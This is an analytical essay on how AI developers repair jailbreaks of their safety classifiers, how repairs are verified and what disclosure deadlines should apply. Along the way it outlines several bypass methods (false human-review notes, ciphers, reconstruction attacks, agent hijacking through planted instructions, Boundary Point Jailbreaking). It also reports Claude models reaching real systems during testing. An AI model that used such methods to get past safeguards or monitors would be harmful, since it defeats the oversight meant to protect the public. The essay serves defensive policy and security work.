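*GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's April 2026 safety report for that model, lists several responses to suspicious accounts, including extra monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, and suspension or a ban in the most worrying cases. A ban stops everything a person does through that account, including techniques the developer hasn't identified yet, but it doesn't stop other people who have the same prompt. Investigators can also learn from the accounts they close. Anthropic's *Detecting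 and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and then used to strengthen its safeguards.

Blocking a known pattern works well when honest users have no reason to write it. Government testers got past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the exchange, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic patched that weakness. Blocking patterns works less well against ciphers and swapped characters, which the testers also used to hide harmful requests, because an attacker can invent a new cipher more easily than a developer can list them all. A pattern filter would not work against Amazon's technique, because programmers routinely ask models to fix code.

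Developers can block more attacks by widening the safety margin. A classifier in effect scores each exchange for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold is quick because it requires no retraining. It catches reworded attacks that scored slightly below the old threshold, but attacks that score as harmless still get through.

A wide margin disrupts some uses of a model more than others. According to an Anthropic figure reported by CSO, Fable 5 switched to the older Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. These accounts can both be true because most sessions have nothing to do with security. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows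 a fallback rate of 100% on one test, ProgramBench. The biology classifier was just as cautious at first. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article from Understanding AI, reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Users can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

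Sending blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the harm of wrongly blocking an innocent user, who still gets an answer. But it is only safe if the weaker model can't do the harmful task. When the new Fable 5 classifier blocks Amazon's technique, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, an attacker can still get roughly what Amazon's researchers got. The repair makes sense as a way to keep people from reaching the abilities that only Fable 5 has, which is what worried officials.

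Switching off a feature is the quick measure that blocks the widest range of attacks. If OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's ability to act on websites, every attack that needs this ability would fail, including those nobody has found. People who rely on the feature would lose it, but they could still use ordinary chat. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost all biology queries. The company says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. This approach wouldn't have suited the "fix this code" problem, because reading and repairing code is one of the model's main uses.

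### Retraining

To retrain its biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research while letting more harmless questions through. This took "several weeks" and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fixing a vulnerability requires much the same steps but may be more urgent, since Anthropic was loosening a safeguard and could take its time.

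Retraining a classifier can reduce both the harmful requests it misses and the harmless ones it refuses, whereas moving its threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Anthropic's classifiers cut Claude's jailbreak rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to company figures in Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026), but they also refused more harmless requests.

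How well a retrained classifier handles new attacks depends on whether engineers train it on one exploit or address the underlying weakness. Government testers built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that Anthropic's classifiers couldn't recognise them. Anthropic writes that it rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching that exploit. But it later found that its classifiers were still vulnerable to reconstruction attacks, which break harmful information into pieces that look harmless, and it then developed a newer design.

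Retraining the model itself is slower, and it can change answers that have nothing to do with the flaw. A new version can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. In OpenAI's tests on cybersecurity conversations, GPT-5.5 followed the company's policy in 92.8% of cases drawn from real use, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, while its score on artificial cases rose slightly. OpenAI was also trying to reduce unnecessary refusals, which may explain some of the drop. The figures don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases.

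If Moussouris is right that removing the ability Amazon exploited would make a model worse at fixing software, the repair belongs in a classifier, which the developer can replace without altering the model. The classifier still has to distinguish an attacker's request from a nearly identical legitimate one, often without information about who sent it.

### The repair of Fable 5

In the days after the June order, security experts expected that a fix would take weeks of research and that new problems might still emerge. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* also quoted a US official who thought patching the jailbreak could end the stand-off. The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, roughly in line with the experts' estimate, but that period included negotiations and a review of the evidence, so the training itself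 may have taken much less time.

Anthropic chose to train an improved classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it now blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still provide some information, but the company says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the protection is better than the 99% figure suggests, because not every classifier failure helps an attacker.

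The figure is hard to assess because Anthropic did not state in its announcement the number of trials, the range of code it used, or whether testers reworded the request. Blocking "fix this code" 99% of the time would be a modest achievement if the tests covered only the programs that Amazon used, but a much bigger one if they covered hundreds of unfamiliar programs and many different wordings.

By Anthropic's account, CAISI found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which is reassuring about the safeguards as a whole. The verdict is weak evidence about the repair, because it also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had got past within days. Figures for how often Amazon's technique worked when CAISI tried it before and after the change would be more useful, but Anthropic gave none. If the US official's account of a rejected first attempt is right, the government's testing was at least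 demanding.

The repair caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging, making the product worse at something Anthropic wants it to do. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had complained about restrictions even before the change.

This kind of repair affects many innocent people because harmless requests far outnumber those from attackers. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding requests come from attackers, and that the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then blocks 99 requests from attackers and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. These numbers are invented, but the proportion will be similar wherever attackers are rare and their requests look ordinary.

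Nobody has published a good measurement of how much worse the stricter safeguards made Fable 5 for its users. Geeky Gadgets' *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* mentions a drop of about 10 points on one benchmark after the model's return, but some of the answers may have come from Opus 4.8, and the site doesn't separate them from Fable 5's. The strictest period lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. With that release, Anthropic expected some users to see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

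### ChatGPT Agent and other dated repairs

OpenAI reports that it repaired the two ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI found in 2025 much faster. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other security measures. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the full attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI reported the attack immediately and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

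OpenAI is the only source for that repair time. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by NIST, which houses CAISI, confirms that CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements, but it gives no repair time and refers readers to the companies' own posts. OpenAI does not mention a retest by CAISI. The claim is plausible because an attack that depends on several weaknesses fails once engineers remove one of them. But OpenAI could have repaired the software bugs without making the agent any harder to hijack.

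Hijacking itself is much harder to eliminate. OpenAI believes the problem may never be "solved" for browser agents, according to a CyberScoop headline cited in FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuing process in which an automated attacker searches for working exploits in the company's browser so that engineers can patch them before criminals find them.

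Timelines are available for two other repairs. Aurascape (2025), a security company, reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on 4 August 2025. OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. Zenity, another security company, reported a flaw called AgentForger on 4 June 2026, in which an invisible agent took instructions from an attacker's emails and sent back the results. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June.

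These cases suggest that flaws in the software around an agent take days to fix, while bypasses of the safeguards take weeks. Four cases are too few to rely on. They also probably make developers look faster than they are, because companies like to publicise quick repairs and a security firm that wants good relations with OpenAI has little reason to complain about slow ones.

### What a verified fix can show

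A verified fix is one that someone has tested, by an agreed standard, and found to work. "Found to work" can mean any of three claims:

- the technique in the report now fails;
- variants of that technique also fail;
- no comparable way past the safeguards exists.

A tester can check whether the reported technique still works by repeating the original prompts on the repaired system. These prompts need to have worked before the repair. Otherwise, their failure might only mean that the tester copied the technique badly.

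Testing variants takes more imagination. For Amazon's technique, a tester could ask the model to "harden" or "clean up" the code, write in another language, spread the request over several messages, or give the task to an agent that works for hours. The tester should write these variants after the developer has finished the repair and not let the developer train on them. Otherwise the classifier may learn to catch only the variants in the test. OpenAI similarly measures refusal training on conversations that don't overlap with the training data.

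Testing can't rule out a comparable bypass, because testers can only sample the possible prompts, and attackers will look for the ones they missed. If a model reads text in units from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^100 possible prompts only 20 units long, and real prompts can be thousands of times longer. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small program never does a certain thing, because they can define that behavior precisely, but nobody has a definition of a dangerous answer precise enough to use in a proof.

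A developer can fix the attacks reported to it without ruling out similar ones, as the testing of GPT-5.6 before its release shows. According to a summary by Penligent, a security company, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI still expected more testing to uncover similar methods. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks automatically.

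An official can ask how much effort it takes to find a new bypass, rather than demand proof that none exists. UK AISI, for example, found a 40-fold difference in this effort between two models. Testers could likewise report that three experts with a certain level of access spent 40 hours looking for a comparable bypass and found none. This claim is limited, but other people can check it, and an official can decide whether 40 hours is enough for the capability at stake.

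A reasonable standard for verifying a repair would require good evidence that the reported technique and its variants fail, and a statement of how hard the testers looked for other attacks that work. It should also require testers to measure how many harmless requests the repair blocks, because a classifier that blocked every request would pass any test that consisted only of attacks.

### How many trials are enough

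Suppose a tester tries the repaired technique 300 times and it never works. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each trial is independent and has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is just under 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after *n* trials with no successes, the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

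A tester needs about 300 trials in which the technique never works to claim with 95% confidence that a repair blocks it in over 99% of cases. If the technique works once, the tester needs 473 trials for the same claim. Anthropic's figure could easily rest on far more trials, but a reader can't tell.

A 1% success rate may also be too high. An attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once with probability

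1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries to 5%, the success rate per try can be no more than about 0.05%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes more than 5,800 trials with no successful attack. Automated testing makes this affordable for a short prompt, but it could be very expensive for an agent that runs for hours on each trial.

The arithmetic depends on the trials being independent, and they often aren't. If a tester runs 30 programs ten times each and the model always treats the same program the same way, the 300 trials provide only 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the upper bound is about 9.5%. Testers should therefore report the number of different programs and wordings as well as the total number of runs.

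Testers should also choose a rule for when to stop before they begin. If an attack still succeeds 1% of the time, about one in 20 batches of 300 trials will show no successes by chance, so a company that starts a new batch after every failed one will eventually get the result it wants. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that continues a test where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

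Even if the test is run perfectly, the 1% bound applies only to attacks like the ones the tester tried. It doesn't show whether a skilled attacker with a new idea would have a much better chance of succeeding or no chance at all.

### How monitoring and bans change the odds

Few attackers get 100 uninterrupted tries at a hosted model, because the developer can see the failed attempts. If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans an account after ten blocked attempts, the chance from that account falls to about 10%, but an attacker with ten accounts again has a 63% chance. How much a ban helps therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts and whether the developer notices that the same person is behind them.

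UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological safeguards gives some evidence that this works in practice. Towards the end of several months of testing, the testers still needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they triggered many moderation flags in the process. OpenAI had turned off automatic bans so that they could continue. A real attacker would probably have been banned, perhaps many times, before finding a successful attack.

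Bans are less useful once someone has a reliable jailbreak. A person who buys one from its inventor or reads it on a forum may need only one or two tries and may never reach the threshold for a ban, so Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. Monitoring also often detects misuse only after the model has answered.

Amazon's technique is an especially difficult case because a failed attack looks the same as an ordinary request that the classifier blocked by mistake. If a programmer sends 200 coding requests a week and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, a rule that bans people after ten flags would ban the programmer in about five weeks. Counting flags therefore isn't enough to tell attackers from ordinary users in this case. OpenAI's enforcement also considers whether an account shows malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards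 harmful results, and human reviewers check some accounts.

### Who should test, and with what access

The developer should test a repair first, because it can do so fastest and has everything the test requires. Someone else should then confirm the result, because engineers tend to check for the problems they had in mind when they built the repair, and because the developer may be under pressure to restore the model quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic was losing customers every day that Fable 5 stayed offline.

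The finder is the natural choice to repeat the reported technique and needs only an ordinary account. Testing variants and looking for new bypasses requires specialists with deeper access. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers models with some or all protections removed, early versions of their safeguards, and details of their internal rules. OpenAI also let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and Anthropic gave testers live classifier scores.

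Testers find weaknesses much faster when they can see the classifier's scores. An outsider whose request fails learns only that the classifier blocked it, while a tester who sees that one rewording lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.6 knows to continue in that direction. But a government team's success with this access doesn't show that an ordinary attacker could do the same, as OpenAI points out about UK AISI's results. A good verification would include one round of testing with deep access to find weaknesses and another through an ordinary account, with bans switched on, to see how useful those weaknesses are to an attacker.

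Testers also need to know which model answered. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to degrade answers to some questions about AI development without telling the user, but switched to a visible fallback after an outcry. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed" and so take longer to get right, while invisible ones can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Hiding a safeguard may slow attackers a little, but it also keeps honest testers from distinguishing a successful block from a bad answer. The developer should at least show testers what happened.

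Testers must check a repair on the version that the public uses. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then made several changes, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards because the copy OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that its other outside testers had confirmed. That is decent evidence that the safeguards stop those attacks, but it doesn't verify that OpenAI fixed the jailbreak UK AISI found.

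A safeguard can also be missing from part of the live service. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, until April 2026. A tester who checked only the public app would have found the classifiers working. Tests of a repair should therefore cover every route to the model, including the API and the cloud platforms of other companies.

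Deep access has its own risks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their abilities, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. A few days later, UK AISI reported its own incident involving Mythos 5. An organisation that verifies repairs on unprotected models needs to show that it can contain them, which rules out many otherwise capable testers. Most work on a reported technique and its variants can use the protected model, which avoids this problem.

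Someone also has to repeat the tests when the safeguards change. Fable 5.1 came with fewer cybersecurity interventions, which was good for programmers, but a classifier that lets more requests through could let Amazon's technique through again. Automated tests from the June repair would be easy to rerun before each update, and a developer could give the results to CAISI along with the new model.

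## How long a developer should have to fix a flaw

People debating how long developers should have to fix a flaw often confuse the time allowed for a quick mitigation with the time a researcher must wait before publishing. By one account, US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes on 12 June 2026 to mitigate a risk by taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The wait before publishing can be indefinite, since a researcher who reports a jailbreak through one of Anthropic's private bounty programmes may have to keep quiet about it even after the company has fixed it.

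### Four clocks

A report of a vulnerability starts four clocks:

| Clock | What has to happen | What follows if time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Someone at the developer confirms that the report arrived | The finder turns to a coordinator, a government or the public |
| First mitigation | The developer lowers the risk, for example by closing accounts or switching off a feature | Attackers can keep using the flaw, and officials may want the model offline |
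| Complete fix | The developer repairs the weakness and someone verifies the repair | Users keep paying for the stopgap, or the developer faces whatever penalty a contract or regulator has set |
| Publication | The finder waits before releasing details | The finder may publish, whether or not a fix exists |

Acknowledging a report should be the easiest deadline to meet. In July, five cybersecurity bodies from four countries published a joint guide, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It recommends acknowledging reports within a set period, such as two to three business days, according to TechInformed. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises an answer within three business days for reports of flaws in the company's websites and systems. Anthropic asks people to send jailbreaks to a separate email address,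 and the policy sets no deadline for answering those reports.

At many companies, the deadline for fixing a flaw can't start because there is no channel for reporting one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The deadline should keep running after an automated reply like the one Barton-Cooper got from xAI, because such a reply doesn't show that anyone has read the report.

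The deadlines for mitigating a flaw and for fixing it are the easiest to confuse. A developer might block an attacker's account in an hour but need a month to retrain the classifier. Some deadlines can be met with either a mitigation or a fix. For example, when attackers are already exploiting a software bug that Claude has found, Anthropic gives the software's maintainer seven days for "a patch or mitigation".

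### The deadlines for software

Most well-known deadlines in software security set when a flaw will be made public. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard. CERT/CC explains that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help.

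Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, long had a different rule, called the *90+30 policy*. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and users then had 30 days to install it before the team published the details. In November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, and will cut this period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

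There is no standard deadline for fixing a flaw. Rapid7, a security company, allows 60 days and sometimes 30 more. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA may publish a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to reach a vendor that doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule.

Some evidence suggests that firm deadlines speed up repairs. Project Zero (2019) observed one vendor responding 40% faster over seven years and another doubling how often it released security updates. The team chose these examples, so they may be its best ones. But it had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, which suggests that most vendors can cope with a firm deadline.

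CISA's orders to federal agencies are another kind of deadline, because they bind the organisations that run the software. On 10 June, two days before the order on Fable 5, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced its earlier directives on patching. The old rule gave agencies a flat 14 days for most flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The new one asks four yes-or-no questions: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the resulting deadlines:

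| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | Attackers have exploited the flaw and it gives total control |
| 3 days | No known exploitation, but the system is exposed and an automated attack would give total control |
| 14 days | Most other exploited flaws |
| 60 days | Lower-risk flaws, such as one that gives partial control of an unexposed system |
| Next scheduled upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

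When CISA tried the method at one large agency, 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services sold to the government, those services must adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. The directive doesn't set a deadline for fixing jailbreaks, because CISA publishes its answers for flaws listed in the CVE catalogue and jailbreaks don't normally appear there.

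### Whether AI has shortened the deadlines

Project Zero, Anthropic and CISA all gave AI as a reason for their changes in 2026. Project Zero argues that language models help attackers find bugs and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. Attackers can also use them to work out an exploit from a patch almost immediately, so waiting a month after the patch no longer protects anyone. The team also made its change because it now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

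Anthropic announced its change three days after Project Zero did. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers will get 30 days to fix critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days to fix the rest. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* reports that Anthropic used to assume two people were unlikely to find the same bug, but said on its blog that it now sees bugs rediscovered more often.

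AI has led to shorter deadlines, but most of them aren't in force yet. Anthropic's new deadlines apply to reports from 1 January 2027. Until February, Project Zero still gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. CERT/CC's general deadline is still 45 days, and VulnCheck kept its 120-day deadline when it revised its policy in March.

Repairs haven't sped up as much as discovery has. Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reports that an earlier Mythos model had found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software, of which developers were confirmed to have dealt with only 97 by 22 May. The figures don't give an exact repair rate, because Anthropic limits how many reports it sends to what maintainers can handle, and some maintainers may not have heard about their flaws yet. The researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according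 to ITPro. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that vendors consulted by Project Zero also feared having to fix the bugs it reported before more severe ones.

### What changes when the flaw is in a model

A software deadline includes time for users to learn about a patch, test it and install it. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully resolve known exploited flaws, according to figures Tenable cites. Users of a hosted model don't need this time, because they all get the repair as soon as the developer deploys it. Attackers also can't take apart a new classifier to see what changed, because it stays on the developer's servers, so they have to probe it from outside. A finder may therefore need to wait only days after a verified fix before publishing, unless the same technique works on other companies' models.

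One reason to give developers more time is that a retrained classifier needs hundreds of test runs and may block legitimate work. Project Zero similarly gave processor makers 216 days to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in chip design, and it still makes occasional exceptions for hardware.

Publishing a jailbreak also does less good than publishing a software bug. When CERT/CC publishes a bug, the people who run the software can disconnect it or change a setting. A customer of a hosted model can't stop a stranger from jailbreaking it, and the likely victims may not be customers. Releasing the full prompt when the deadline passes would mainly help attackers. The finder could instead publish that an unfixed jailbreak exists, how serious it is and when the developer learned of it, which would keep pressure on the developer without giving attackers the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want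 something similar, with confidentiality agreements that let researchers describe their work at a high level once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed.

### How fast secrecy wears out

Suppose a finder has reported a flaw privately, and each day afterward there is a 2% chance that someone else finds it. The chance that someone else has found it after *t* days is 1 − 0.98^*t*, or about 13% after 7 days and 84% after 90.

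It also matters how long the second finder can use the flaw. Somebody who finds it the day before the fix gets one day, while somebody who finds it early in a 90-day window gets almost three months. Averaged over every possibility, including the one where nobody finds it, outsiders have the flaw for

*T* − (1 − 0.98^*T*) / 0.0202

days out of a window of *T* days, where 0.0202 is −ln 0.98.

| Time until the flaw is closed | Chance that someone else has found it | Average time that outsiders have it |
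|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 14 minutes |
| 3 days | 6% | 2 hours |
| 7 days | 13% | 11 hours |
| 30 days | 45% | 7.5 days |
| 45 days | 60% | 15 days |
| 90 days | 84% | 49 days |

A 90-day window is about 13 times as long as a 7-day window, but outsiders get about 100 times as much use of the flaw during it.

A flaw's severity doesn't change these figures, but it increases the harm someone can do with each day of use, so the same 11 hours might be trivial for one jailbreak and disastrous for another. If a technique is on a public forum, outsiders have it for the entire 7 days instead of an average of 11 hours, and there may be thousands of them. Active misuse also removes the benefit of secrecy, since at least one attacker has the flaw from the start. In both cases, how long attackers can use the flaw depends only on how quickly the developer fixes it.

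The 2% is an invented figure, and the true rate varies widely. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a software bug that drew eleven reports in six weeks. If the ten later reports had come at a steady rate, the chance of a second report within a week of the first would have been about 81%. People write about cases like this because they are striking, so most bugs are probably rediscovered more slowly.

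How soon others find a jailbreak depends on how odd the prompt is. Anyone might type "fix this code", while an elaborate cipher could stay secret for months. Automated search is making even difficult techniques easier to find. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method UK AISI developed in February 2026 that gives outsiders a substitute for the classifier scores government testers can see. The method adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through. The share that gets through serves as a score. The attacker improves the attack text to raise that score while gradually removing the distortions, until the prompts read normally and still work. Such a search produces many blocked requests, so a developer that watches for them has a chance of noticing the attack.

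### Ninety minutes, or no limit at all

The 90-minute deadline that a source at Anthropic described to Axios was for withdrawing two models, so it belongs to the mitigation clock. At a rediscovery rate of 2% a day, the chance that someone else would find Amazon's technique was about 0.1% over 90 minutes and 0.5% over six hours. Even at 20% a day, which is plausible for such a simple prompt, the chances were 1.4% and 5.4%. The risk of rediscovery alone is therefore a poor reason to choose 90 minutes over six hours, in which Anthropic could at least have repeated Amazon's prompts on other models and shown officials the results.

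A very short deadline would make more sense if attackers were using the technique, but public accounts of the dispute describe a finding by researchers and no ongoing attack. Even for software flaws that attackers are exploiting, CISA recommends that agencies take up to two hours to decide whether the fastest deadline applies and up to 24 hours to install critical patches, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

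The government has two good replies. First, Amazon had told Anthropic about the technique separately, so the company may have known about it for a day or more by the time officials called. Second, if officials were right that the technique exposed Mythos-level hacking, even a small chance that someone else would rediscover it could have been unacceptable. The second reply depends on a judgement of severity that nobody had properly tested by that Friday.

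Some companies set no time limit. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines "open-ended by default" for bugs that OpenAI finds in other people's software. The company expected its models to find more complex bugs, which might take more time and closer cooperation to fix, and it kept the right to publish when the public interest required it. This policy gives overworked maintainers more time. But if the chance of someone else finding a flaw is 2% a day, there is a 97% chance that someone has found it after six months, and by then keeping it secret offers little protection.

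Open-ended secrecy is harder to defend when a developer imposes it on people who report flaws in its own model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks that help with weapons of mass destruction forbids participants to discuss even resolved findings without consent, and that OpenAI's agreements are similarly broad. SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the joint guide CISA helped write advises against such blanket agreements. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is better because anyone can submit without signing an agreement, and can publish after coordinating the date with the company.

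Anthropic also has a double standard on deadlines. It will soon give other companies 30 days to fix a serious bug before it publishes. For flaws in its own systems, its policy commits it only to prompt action, and finders are asked to wait for written notice. Jailbreaks are often harder to fix than bugs, which could justify a longer deadline but doesn't justify having no deadline at all.

Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by people from several disciplines, and that disclosure programmes are therefore not the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if a complete fix does take long-term work, the developer can still be expected to lower the risk in the meantime.

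### Deadlines tied to severity

Most proposals for AI models tie the speed of the response to the severity of the flaw, but few give a number of days. For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after it confirms the severity. The promise doesn't limit how long confirmation may take. The draft CJS scale doesn't set repair periods for any of its levels.

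CNAS recommends that governments respond more strongly and quickly to higher risks, with measures ranging from patching the jailbreak to restricting access to verified users or withdrawing the model from the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an embargo that allows "reasonable time to fix", run by an independent clearinghouse that would also publish each model's average repair time. Regulators could use those statistics to set mandatory deadlines, which would be guesswork today. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) advises researchers who study language systems to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publishing. That is close to the older software norms, but it is a timeline for publication rather than for mitigation. California's and New York's AI laws set time limits only for reporting incidents.

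The rediscovery example shows how a schedule could work. For windows of up to a few weeks, halving the window cuts the average time outsiders have the flaw to about a quarter. Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, halving the window at each level keeps the expected harm roughly constant. Starting from an arbitrary 28 days for the lowest level gives these times for closing off the flaw, by a mitigation if the fix isn't ready:

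| Severity | Flaw still secret | Same expected harm if one attacker already has it |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 (low) | 28 days | 6.6 days |
| CJS-2 (medium) | 14 days | 1.8 days |
| CJS-3 (high) | 7 days | 11 hours |
| CJS-4 (critical) | 3.5 days | 3 hours |

Every number would change with a different starting point or rediscovery rate. The more reliable conclusion is that deadlines of a few hours are suited to severe flaws that attackers already have. A published jailbreak would need an even shorter deadline, because many people could use it at once. The CJS scale already gives extra points to public techniques, so a regulator using such a schedule would have to avoid counting publicity twice.

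A deadline should reflect both how much damage a flaw can do and how likely attackers are to find it. Project Zero rejects severity-based deadlines, arguing correctly that severity affects the damage but not the likelihood of discovery. But it can use a flat deadline because it reports only serious bugs, whereas developers also receive reports of trivial jailbreaks.

Disputes over the score are a bigger problem, as happened in June. When Anthropic and a software maintainer disagree about a bug, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view unless there is credible evidence that attackers are using the bug. If governments applied the same rule to jailbreaks and deferred to the developer, Anthropic's own rating of Amazon's finding would have set Anthropic's deadline. CISA's directive avoids many of these disputes because it relies on four simple questions, three of which CISA answers itself.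 A government tester could likewise establish whether a jailbreak is public, whether anyone is misusing it and whether it works on a whole class of requests, all of which are easier to check than capability gain. While the rest of the score is in dispute, the developer could work to the shorter deadline for mitigation and the longer one for the fix.

Anthropic's CJS draft lets assessors raise the level of a jailbreak that will take a long time to patch. That makes sense as a measure of danger, but if the level also set the deadline for a complete fix, the hardest repairs would get the least time.

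Short deadlines can also produce bad repairs. The first patch for Log4Shell didn't fully fix the flaw, and developers had to release several more updates, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys bugs from researchers and reports them to vendors, had seen so many ineffective patches that it cut its usual 120-day deadline to between 30 and 90 days for flaws that resulted from a failed patch. The shorter deadline gives vendors a reason to get the repair right the first time, though it could rush the second attempt.

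A developer short of time can meet a deadline by blocking a wider range of requests until the reported prompt stops working. This can look like a good fix even though it also blocks harmless requests from honest users. The deadline for a complete fix should therefore count as met only when the fix has been verified, with a measurement of how many harmless requests it blocks.

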